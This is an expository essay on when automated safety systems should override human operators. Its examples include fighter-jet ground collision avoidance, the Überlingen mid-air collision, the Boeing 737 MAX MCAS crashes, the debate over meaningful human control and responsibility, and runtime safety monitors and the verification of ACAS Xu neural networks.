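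Older F-16s could only warn the pilot of a ground collision. A pilot writing for the website Fighter Sweep recalls that the warning usually came late and that it gave false alarms. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which uses conventional logic, flies the recovery itself. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to check the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position, and starts to pull up "at the last instant".

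*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the system's designers ranked avoiding nuisances above recovering the aircraft, which is why it waits to act. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Pilots who expected unwanted pull-ups would have good reason to switch the system off.

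Most of this conflict disappears if the machine waits before acting. Suppose an aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 200 m/s, and so loses 100 metres of height every second. If it can pull up with a net acceleration of four times gravity, it follows a circle with a radius of v²/4g, or about 1,020 metres. It loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 140 metres, during the pull-up before it levels out.

An automatic system can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 140 metres above flat ground, plus a safety margin. A warning that gives the pilot 2 seconds to respond has to sound at 340 metres. A pilot who always starts the pull-up at 250 metres would hear a false warning on every dive, but the automatic system would never need to take over. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before the system acts, so the lack of a response is evidence that something is wrong.

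The engineers used a pilot-activated recovery system to develop their criteria for a nuisance. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that, after 2010, testing also led engineers to adjust the predicted flight path, the recovery manoeuvre and the height margins to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisances.

In 2016, Auto GCAS recovered an F-16 whose pilot had lost consciousness. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes this as the fourth confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counted 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin later counted 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

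The numbers are small and come from organisations that developed the system, but each save is fairly convincing because the aircraft was moments from the ground and the pilot had not pulled up. Automatic braking in a car gives weaker evidence, since the driver might still have braked or steered in time.

The counts include only successes, so we cannot calculate a failure rate from them. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, but that figure describes the system's capability and is not a measured result.

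The design paper describes situations in which neither the pilot nor the computer can physically save the aircraft, such as when a pilot flies into a canyon with no way out or starts a manoeuvre without enough height or speed to complete it. The system also relies on GPS and a stored map, so it can fail if the position is wrong or an obstacle is missing from the map.

### Does automatic action surrender human control?

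A common principle in automation design is that people must have final authority over machines. A machine that acts without permission breaks that principle, at least for a few seconds. Inagaki and Sheridan question whether a machine should do nothing when it detects that a person is too late to act. If the driver is distracted or the pilot is unconscious, the machine isn't overruling anyone's decision, because nobody is making one. People also choose beforehand what will trigger the machine's action, and can change it afterwards.

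This answer works well for people who cannot act, but less well for people who choose not to. A driver may decide not to brake after seeing that the object ahead is a plastic bag, or because there is room to steer around it. The model puts this driver in the same category, NA, as a driver looking at a phone.

The best remedy is again for the machine to wait, because fewer people hold back on purpose as the last chance to act approaches. Hyundai's system apparently did not wait long enough. According to the recall report, its camera software could make the car brake earlier than drivers expected. The company changed the software so that the car would brake at a time and distance from the vehicle ahead closer to what drivers expected.

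In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, people readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept a system that prevented them from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people find it easier to accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that forbids what they want to do. But the simulated computer never made a mistake, so the experiments are poor evidence of how people would react to false activations.

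### When the argument fails

The case for automatic action is weak if a false activation does nearly as much harm as the accident. If the harms are equal, automatic action in the worked example is justified only when there are more than about 250 unsafe encounters for every 100,000 safe ones. This may be true of the pump that maintains a patient's blood pressure, where a false activation could do nearly as much harm as the fault, so an alarm for the nurse is the better response to an uncertain fault.

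The argument also fails if the machine has no safe action to take. If its action works only one time in ten, it prevents at most 10 per cent of accidents, while false activations continue at the full rate. A fast response does not help if it is wrong for the danger, as in the Iberian blackout.

Unreliable sensing can reverse the result even when the action is safe and effective. If the computer detects danger in one of every 100 safe encounters, there are 990 false activations in the example instead of 99. The errors may also occur mainly in a few vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V833* (2025) describes a lane-change assistance system that could brake suddenly in cars with one silver paint, because its aluminium could reflect the radar signals. A test of the same model in another colour would not have revealed the fault.

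Engineers need to measure the rate of false activations separately for each version of a system and for the conditions in which it will operate. If they cannot estimate this rate, they cannot show that automatic action is better than a warning. They can still let the machine take a milder step, such as preparing the brakes.

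## Final authority and responsibility when person and machine disagree

Different parties can start a protective action, cancel it and be responsible for the result. When a car brakes automatically, the machine starts the action, the driver can often cancel it, and the manufacturer may be responsible if a false activation injures a passenger. Nobody can cancel an airbag once it fires, but its maker is still responsible for how it works.

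Many writers hold that a person must always have final authority. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that in high-risk operations AI should serve only as a support tool, with people making the final decision. Taken literally, this would rule out automatic braking that relies on a learned model. A weaker version lets the machine act first, as long as a person can cancel its action.

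The usual arguments for either version are that a person may notice something the designers did not foresee, and that someone has to answer for what happens. Accountability does not require a cancel button, because a company can answer for an action that nobody could have stopped. The argument from unforeseen circumstances is stronger, but it depends on how often people are right when they disagree with the machine.

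### Stopping a dangerous lane change

The braking model described earlier concerns a driver who fails to act. Inagaki and Sheridan also model a driver who is about to act dangerously by moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The computer monitors the driver for signs of a lane change, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror. If it detects one, it checks the lane. It can then warn the driver or physically resist the lane change. Soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can overpower it. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it.

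The notation follows the braking model, but A now means that the driver is changing lanes, U that the lane is unsafe, and BO that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre. The probability of preventing an accident is

Warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

Soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

Hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Suppose the computer detects 90 per cent of lane changes and 90 per cent of unsafe lanes, and wrongly classifies 1 per cent of safe lanes as unsafe. Suppose also that drivers abandon the lane change after 60 per cent of correct warnings and yield to soft protection in 80 per cent of cases where it is right.

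| Response | Accidents prevented in 100 dangerous lane changes | Wrong interventions in 10,000 safe lane changes | Effect of a wrong intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 49 | 90 | A needless warning |
| Soft protection | 65 | 90 | The driver has to steer harder |
| Hard protection | 81 | 90 | The driver cannot change lanes |

Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it also blocks all 90 safe lane changes that the computer misjudges. If drivers overpower soft protection in half of those cases, they complete 45 of them. Hard protection is then better only if an accident does more harm than about 2.8 blocked lane changes. That is easily true if a blocked driver only misses an exit, but not if the driver was swerving to avoid a child.

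An override is useful only if people use it more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right. If drivers overpower soft protection 20 per cent of the time whether the machine is right or wrong, they complete 18 safe lane changes that it would have blocked and cause 16 accidents that it would have prevented. The override then achieves almost nothing, even though the driver has final authority.

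Wrong interventions are hard to eliminate here. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that engineers tend to accept false alarms to avoid missing real dangers, and that no single threshold suits drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk. The computer also has to infer the driver's intention early, so it will sometimes predict a lane change that the driver never planned. A warning would then be annoying, but the driver may not notice a stiffer wheel because they are not trying to steer.

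In the simulator experiments mentioned earlier, by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai in 2007 and 2008, drivers accepted automatic braking more readily than a system that stopped them from changing lanes. Their reluctance was specifically about hard protection. Inagaki and Sheridan propose soft protection as a remedy because it lets the driver take authority back. They think the same approach could also help with false braking.

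### The collision over Überlingen

When two airliners come too close, their collision avoidance systems (TCAS) coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002 the pilots had to fly the manoeuvre themselves, so they could refuse it.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident bureau.

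| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend | No instruction |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb as they begin to descend | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and they obey |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | The descent continues |
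| 21:35:10 | The descent continues | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The descent continues | The crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster, but they keep descending | The descent continues |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the designers of TCAS expected pilots to respond immediately, without clearance from the controller, and to be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. The Boeing, whose copilot was away from his seat, took about 12 seconds to reach that rate, and the BFU judged that its crew had reacted correctly.

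On the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on the flight said the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commanding pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's instruction had come only seven seconds before the one from TCAS, and the BFU thinks the crew would probably have followed TCAS if he had not spoken first.

The Tupolev crew had poor guidance. One passage in their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, while another called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The pilots had taken a TCAS course but had not practised in a simulator. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews to follow TCAS even when a controller's instructions conflicted with it.

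The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed the same source, whichever it was, they would probably have avoided the collision. Both aircraft descended about 1,110 feet. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed that far below it, and if the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed, the gap would have been larger. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,110 feet below it.

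A rule that people have final authority would not have solved this problem, because it leaves open which person has it. The controller and both commanding pilots were exercising authority, and each had a reason for their actions.

The same conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's crew kept descending after TCAS told them to climb, while a DC-10 descended as its own TCAS instructed. The crews could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people, according to the FAA.

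### Giving the collision avoidance system priority

The International Civil Aviation Organization strengthened its procedures from November 2003. The current British rule, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the collision avoidance system's instruction even if it conflicts with the air traffic controller's, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from the system's instruction only if following it would endanger the aircraft.

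The rule also moves responsibility at a definite moment. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, or leaves the assigned path to follow one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. Nor may the controller try to change its path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges that the aircraft has resumed, or is resuming, its earlier clearance. (In the second case, the pilot must also accept a new clearance.)

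Giving the machine priority makes sense here because TCAS coordinates both aircraft and does not depend on the controller, whose mistake may have created the danger. Engineers also improved TCAS so that version 7.1, published in 2008, can reverse its instructions in more situations where both aircraft are climbing or descending together.

But a rule does not ensure that pilots obey. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) examined radar data from more than nine million flight hours over Europe. Eight seconds after an instruction, pilots had followed it correctly in 38 per cent of cases and were flying in the opposite direction in 34 per cent. For instructions that lasted at least 12 seconds, the eight-second figures were 55 and 18 per cent.

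These compliance numbers may overstate the danger. About two-thirds of the instructions told pilots to level off, often when controllers had separated the aircraft correctly. Radar also measures vertical movement less accurately than an aircraft's own recorders do. However, FlightGlobal reports that compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30 per cent. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a revised edition of the study, still concluded that pilots often fly the instructions incorrectly.

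Lack of practice may be part of the reason. The radar data contained one instruction for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

Another approach is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus (2023) links its development of this function to Überlingen and says it prevents crews from overreacting or reacting incorrectly. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, proposed extending the function to all aircraft with TCAS because pilots often do not respond as the system's design assumes.

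Pilots can still take over, and the international pilots' association, IFALPA, wants them to keep the option of flying the manoeuvre by hand. In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights, Airbus found that crews left the autopilot on during 91 per cent of these events. That suggests they trust the function, but it does not show that they would detect a wrong manoeuvre.

Its request is reasonable, because the automation can fail too. EASA's airworthiness directive *AD 2014-0050R1* (2014) describes simulator sessions in which the autopilot of an Airbus A330 commanded too much vertical speed when the crew switched from one autopilot to the other during the manoeuvre. Another EASA directive, *AD 2017-0196* (2017), concerns TCAS instructions that appeared when there was no danger of collision.

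### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Soon afterwards, two accidents involved software that pilots needed to stop but could not keep from restarting. This was MCAS, conventional flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. AirlineRatings explains that it was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original version relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

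On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a misaligned sensor that made the nose appear about 20 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

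Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency, and use switches that cut electric power to it. A committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) reported that the assessment allowed pilots about four seconds to respond. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator.

The test conditions were also too simple. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure behind it. In the accidents, that failure also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude readings disagree. The Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS because their manuals did not describe it. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Karmini and Mason, 2019) reports that nobody had told them how to respond quickly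 when the system malfunctioned.

After that accident, Boeing told airlines which switches to use. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft still crashed. The times below come from Ethiopia's preliminary accident report (2019).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Just after take-off, the left sensor gives a false reading and the stall warning starts |
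| 05:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds |
| 05:40:12 | The pilots trim the nose partly back up |
| 05:40:20 | MCAS pushes the nose down again |
| 05:40:35 | The first officer suggests the cut-out switches, and the captain agrees |
| 05:41:54 | The first officer reports that trimming by hand is not working |
| 05:43:11 | Two brief electric trim inputs show that the power is back on |
| 05:43:20 | MCAS pushes the nose down for the last time |
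| About 05:44 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The pilots identified the right switches 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying fast, and the air pressed so hard on the tail that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. Restoring electric power gave them back their trim switches, but it also let MCAS act again. All 157 people on board died. Some investigators, including the American board, said that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including its failure to reduce take-off thrust.

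The pilots formally had final authority throughout, since they could cut the power at any time. But to use that authority they had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault among several alarms, and cutting the power also took away their easiest way of undoing what the machine had done.

Boeing's redesign reduced what MCAS could do. The new software compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than a set amount. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. American regulators also required simulator training before pilots flew the aircraft again.

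### Who should prevail?

The Überlingen collision would not have happened if both crews had followed the instructions from their collision-avoidance systems, but in the 737 MAX accidents, letting the automation act unopposed would have meant flying into the ground. Someone who had studied only one of these cases could easily draw the wrong general rule about when crews should defer to automation.

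A better test is which party is more likely to be right when they disagree, and how much harm follows if the wrong one prevails. Let q be the probability that the machine is right in a disagreement. It should prevail if

q × H(person wrong) > (1 − q) × H(machine wrong)

where H is the harm of following the party named when it is wrong. If the harms are equal, the machine should prevail whenever q is above one half.

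A machine's overall accuracy is different from its accuracy in the cases where it disagrees with a person. Suppose a machine is right in 99 per cent of yes-or-no decisions and a person in 95 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. In 10,000 decisions, they disagree 590 times. The machine is right in 495 of those cases, or 84 per cent, which favours giving it priority.

Suppose a sensor fails on one flight and makes the machine wrong every time. The person is then right in every disagreement, so q falls to zero. The machine's excellent average record doesn't help on that flight, and a rule that always gave the machine priority would be disastrous.

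Priority should therefore depend on whether the machine's information is still sound. Comparing two sensors cannot always show which is wrong, but it can show that the machine should stop acting on either. TCAS is often right when a controller has overlooked a conflict, but the rule still lets pilots depart from a TCAS instruction that would endanger the aircraft.

Pilots with half a minute left cannot estimate q, so designers and regulators have to apply the test beforehand and turn the result into a rule that crews can practise. Having a consistent rule mattered more at Überlingen than having a perfect one.

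### Moral crumple zones

Giving people authority they cannot use may also make them take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

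Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes although the control room's information about a stuck valve was misleading. She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly with unreliable speed readings.

The Uber crash in Arizona described earlier is a harder case. Chiodo and colleagues report that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not alert the safety driver until 0.2 seconds before. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family.

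The late alert does not fully excuse the driver, who was not watching the road. But Uber had designed the monotonous job and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, so the driver also served as a crumple zone, absorbing blame that belonged to the company.

The Überlingen collision shows how individuals can end up with the blame even when investigators also identify wider causes. The BFU listed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent as immediate causes. It also listed contradictory international rules and a management that for years had tolerated one controller working alone at night while a colleague rested. On the night of the collision, the controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled a visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict more than two minutes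 before the collision but could not get through to warn him.

The report said its purpose was not to assign blame, but Swissinfo covered it under the headline *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, while noting that the Swiss air traffic agency was partly to blame. By then, a man who had lost his family in the collision had killed the controller. A Swiss court later convicted four other employees of the agency, three of them managers, of negligent manslaughter.

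Elish's idea is a useful warning, but it does not show that an operator is blameless whenever a machine is involved. Whether an operator is to blame depends on what they knew, what they could have done and how much time they had. These factors are close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight.

### Meaningful human control

A demand for human control can be met without giving a person a stop button. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons, and Liu and Xu note that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. The most developed philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018).

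They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for a system that includes machines:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
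- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The early airbags that killed small children partly failed the tracking condition, because the reason for having an airbag is to protect the occupant. Later weight-sensing designs respond better to that reason, although they give nobody more control during a crash.

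Control at design time can therefore satisfy both conditions, and the account explicitly allows the person who understands the system to be a designer. Such control works best when the function is narrow and the engineers know the conditions it will operate in.

MCAS was narrow too, but it failed. The software was meant to push the nose down when it was too high, but it kept doing so when it was not. Tracing is harder to judge. Boeing's engineers understood what MCAS normally did, but they had not properly assessed how its failure would appear to a crew, and the pilots knew even less. Someone who has to answer for a system's failures needs to understand more than its intended behaviour.

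Learned models make both conditions harder to meet. A camera system may respond to a pattern that usually accompanies pedestrians rather than to the pedestrians, and the difference may appear only in an unusual scene. Its designers may know how often it fails without being able to predict when. They can still understand it well enough to be responsible for deciding where to use it, if they have tested it in the circumstances it will face there and someone remains in charge of checking whether those circumstances have changed.

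This undermines Liu and Xu's claim that people must make every high-risk decision themselves. But they also describe meaningful human control as a way to keep people accountable without constant operational control, and this position is more convincing for actions that take less than a second.

A serious objection is that a company could meet the tracing condition on paper by naming a responsible engineer who has no power to delay the product. This would only move the crumple zone from the cockpit to the design office. The condition also does not define how much understanding is enough.

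### Does explainability cost responsibility?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that arrangements which make a decision easier to explain also make responsibility for it harder to assign. They base this on the difference between endpoint action, in which the person gives a single answer, and involved interaction, in which the person answers several questions from the machine along the way.

Each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so involved interaction breaks one large black box into several smaller ones and makes the process easier to explain. But the more often person and machine respond to each other, the harder it is to tell which of them caused a bad result. With endpoint action, the person's contribution is clear but the machine's reasoning remains hidden. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

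The trade-off is plausible for a long session with a system that adapts to its user. Suppose a planning program asks a doctor 20 yes-or-no questions about a radiotherapy plan, and the final plan harms the patient. If the program is deterministic and keeps a record, investigators can rerun it 20 times, changing one answer each time, to see which changes would have prevented the harm. But if the harm depended on a combination of answers, they might need to test up to 2²⁰ combinations, which is more than a million. Changing an early answer might also lead the program to ask a question the doctor never answered.

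Even so, the trade-off is avoidable in some cases. Chiodo and colleagues observe that a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, as in their route-planning example, is computationally equivalent to one choice from a long list. If the same answers lead to the same result, the person contributes the same thing in both formats. Separate questions make the process easier to follow without making the person's responsibility less clear.

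Simple conventional systems are another counterexample, because in them explainability and clear responsibility go together. An engineer can explain exactly why a relief valve opened, and it is usually easy to find out who chose the pressure limit and who maintained the valve. With an undocumented neural network, a decision may be both unexplained and hard to attribute to anyone.

The argument also relies too much on tracing causes to assign responsibility. Clear duties set in advance can settle some questions of responsibility that causal analysis cannot. In the Uber crash, it was easy to identify the person who failed to intervene, but that did not settle how to divide responsibility between driver and company. The collision avoidance rule, by contrast, determines when a controller's responsibility for separation ends, even if the exchange between pilots, controller and machine is hard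 to reconstruct.

Chiodo and colleagues do not want the person to take the blame just because the person's part is easy to identify. When the causes cannot be separated, they suggest drawing on British cases in which courts divided liability among employers who had exposed the same worker to asbestos.

### The case for holding companies responsible

Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argues that companies should bear more of the responsibility because they control the conditions in which people supervise machines. A law that requires someone to catch errors they cannot reliably see sets that person up to fail. Htin would instead make developers show that their systems are robust, and make the organisations that use them provide suitable interfaces and train staff to handle failures. Both would have to monitor the systems in use.

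Htin also appeals to the economic principle that responsibility should fall on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. With the 737 MAX, for example, Boeing could change the software once to compare two sensors that every aircraft already had, whereas airlines would have had to train thousands of pilots to recognise a confusing failure within seconds. The software change would also protect crews who were not performing at their best.

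The strongest reply is that making companies responsible for everything would give them little incentive to let people use their judgement, and might make users careless. In a related point about the 737 MAX, the pilot and writer James Albright (2019) worries that the argument over blame could obscure the need for better pilot training. Manufacturers also cannot control everything that happens after a sale. Bellamy (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators made 89 findings about the Lion Air crash and did not single out one cause. The findings included problems with the sensor, training, certification and pilots' reporting of faults.

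Holding companies responsible does not have to excuse individuals. Chiodo and colleagues make an exception for people who act maliciously or with serious negligence, though they still expect designers to build in protection against this. Individuals can also keep their ordinary duties, as long as they have the time and knowledge to carry them out.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches and landed safely in Jakarta. But they did not mention the stall warning or the switches in their maintenance report. It is fair to expect pilots to write down what they did after landing safely, even though it would be unfair to expect a crew to diagnose MCAS in four seconds.

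## Human control through limits set in advance

People can control decisions they have no time to review by choosing beforehand when a machine may operate, what limits it must keep to, what it falls back on and when it must leave service. For example, the operator of a driverless shuttle might let it run only on one mapped route in daylight, at no more than 20 m/s, with braking to a stop as the fallback. The operator might also withdraw it after a set number of emergency stops in a month. The people who made those choices can answer for those choices even though nobody approves each stop.

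Such limits need equipment that enforces them as fast as the machine acts. A runtime monitor is a simple, independent check that replaces a controller's command when the command would break a preset safety limit.

### How a runtime monitor works

Engineers call this method runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out a cycle that repeats throughout operation:

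1. A complex controller, which may be a learned model, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state in which that command would leave the vehicle.
3. The monitor checks whether a verified backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over.

The third step is necessary because a crash can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car in states from which it can still stop in time, a smaller set than the states in which it has not yet crashed.

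If the vehicle starts in that smaller set, it stays there, because every command the monitor accepts leaves a working fallback to use if the monitor rejects the next one. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller reaches its decisions, so engineers can retrain a neural network without repeating the proof, and the controller can even be a person. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground, is a runtime monitor with the pilot as the complex controller.

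Designers must also decide when the complex controller regains control. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, the system may switch rapidly back and forth. Designers can instead leave the backup in charge until a set condition is met, such as a person inspecting the vehicle. There is no universal rule for switching, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design one for each use.

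### Stopping within 42 metres

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its engineers guarantee braking of 5 m/s² and allow a delay of 0.1 seconds, which covers both the wait for the monitor's next check and the time the brakes take to respond. The vehicle needs

D = vτ + v²/2a = 20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 40 = 42 metres

where v is the speed, τ the delay and a the deceleration. The monitor must intervene by the time the obstacle is 42 metres away.

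At 43 metres, the monitor can accept a command to hold the speed, because after 0.1 seconds the vehicle will have 41 metres left and need 40 to stop. It must reject a command to accelerate at 3 m/s², because the vehicle would then be travelling at 20.3 m/s and need 41.2 metres to stop, with only 41.0 left.

The calculation looks like pure physics, but people chose most of what goes into it:

| Quantity | Value | Human judgement |
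|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 m/s | Sensors measure the speed, but people set the maximum |
| Delay | 0.1 s | Whether to allow for the typical delay or the worst one |
| Braking | 5 m/s² | Which roads, tyres and loads the guarantee covers |
| Safety margin | 0 m | How much measurement error to allow for, and how close to the obstacle the vehicle may stop |

On a slippery road that allows only 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 2 + 100 = 102 metres to stop. A monitor still set for 5 m/s² will intervene 42 metres from the obstacle, and the vehicle will hit it at about 56 km/h even though the monitor worked as its designers specified. Many monitors predict from a single nominal model of the system, as in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), and Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from its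 model.

Engineers could make the monitor assume 2 m/s² at all times, but it would brake at 102 metres on dry roads too. They could estimate the road's grip during the journey, but the estimate may be wrong. The operator could also forbid driving in icy weather or lower the speed limit. At 12.7 m/s (about 46 km/h), the vehicle can stop within 42 metres even on the slippery road.

### Collision avoidance worked out beforehand

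In aviation, engineers have worked out a machine's response to each situation before the flight. One example is ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored as a successor to TCAS. ACAS Xa is for airliners, Xo for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced runways, Xu for larger uncrewed aircraft, sXu for small drones and Xr for helicopters and similar aircraft.

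The developers start with a model of how two aircraft may move in the coming seconds, including how pilots may respond to advice. They assign a very large penalty to a near collision and smaller penalties to issuing an alert or reversing an earlier alert. An optimisation program then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to calculate the expected penalty for each possible piece of advice in each situation. The developers store the results in tables. In flight, the computer only has to estimate the current situation and look up the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

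Suppose the developers set a penalty of 10,000 points for a near collision and 10 for an alert. If waiting leaves a 0.3 per cent chance of a near collision, its expected penalty is 30. If an alert reduces that chance to 0.05 per cent, its expected penalty is 5 + 10, or 15, so the system alerts the pilot. If the developers had set the penalty for an alert at 30, the total would be 35 and the system would wait. Choosing the penalties is therefore a human judgement about how many needless alerts to accept to prevent a collision.

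Developers ran the tables through large numbers of simulated encounters before the system entered service. Others checked them mathematically. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved conditions under which advice is safe, then found cases in which a development version of ACAS X gave advice that conflicted with those conditions.

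ACAS Xu also became a famous test for neural networks. Its tables took up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to imitate an early version. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then introduced *Reluplex*, a program for proving properties of these networks, for example that they would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Each network has 300 units that can be on or off, giving more than 10⁹⁰ combinations, and the program avoids checking most of them separately. It proved many of the properties and found inputs that violated others.

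That work is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers can use newer programs to answer nearly all the standard questions about these networks within minutes. They have moved on to whether the aircraft actually avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, found collisions even when the sensors were perfect, the advice was followed instantly and the intruder flew straight. A property of one network's output does not guarantee a safe flight, because each piece of advice changes the situation in which the next one applies.

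In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed a remedy similar to a runtime monitor. Their design uses networks where engineers can show that the networks match the original tables closely enough, and keeps parts of those tables for the rest.

The networks in ACAS Xu are tiny by current standards. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as still infeasible. It proposes allowing the learned controller to act only when its safety assumptions hold.

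### Hazards the monitor does not cover

A monitor protects only against the dangers its designers included. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) pairs a learned driving system with a conventional obstacle detector that uses laser measurements. Its proof assumes stationary obstacles and also covers those moving away, but it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or an oncoming car. If an oncoming car has the same speed, delay and brakes as the vehicle in the earlier example, the two need 84 metres between them, not 42.

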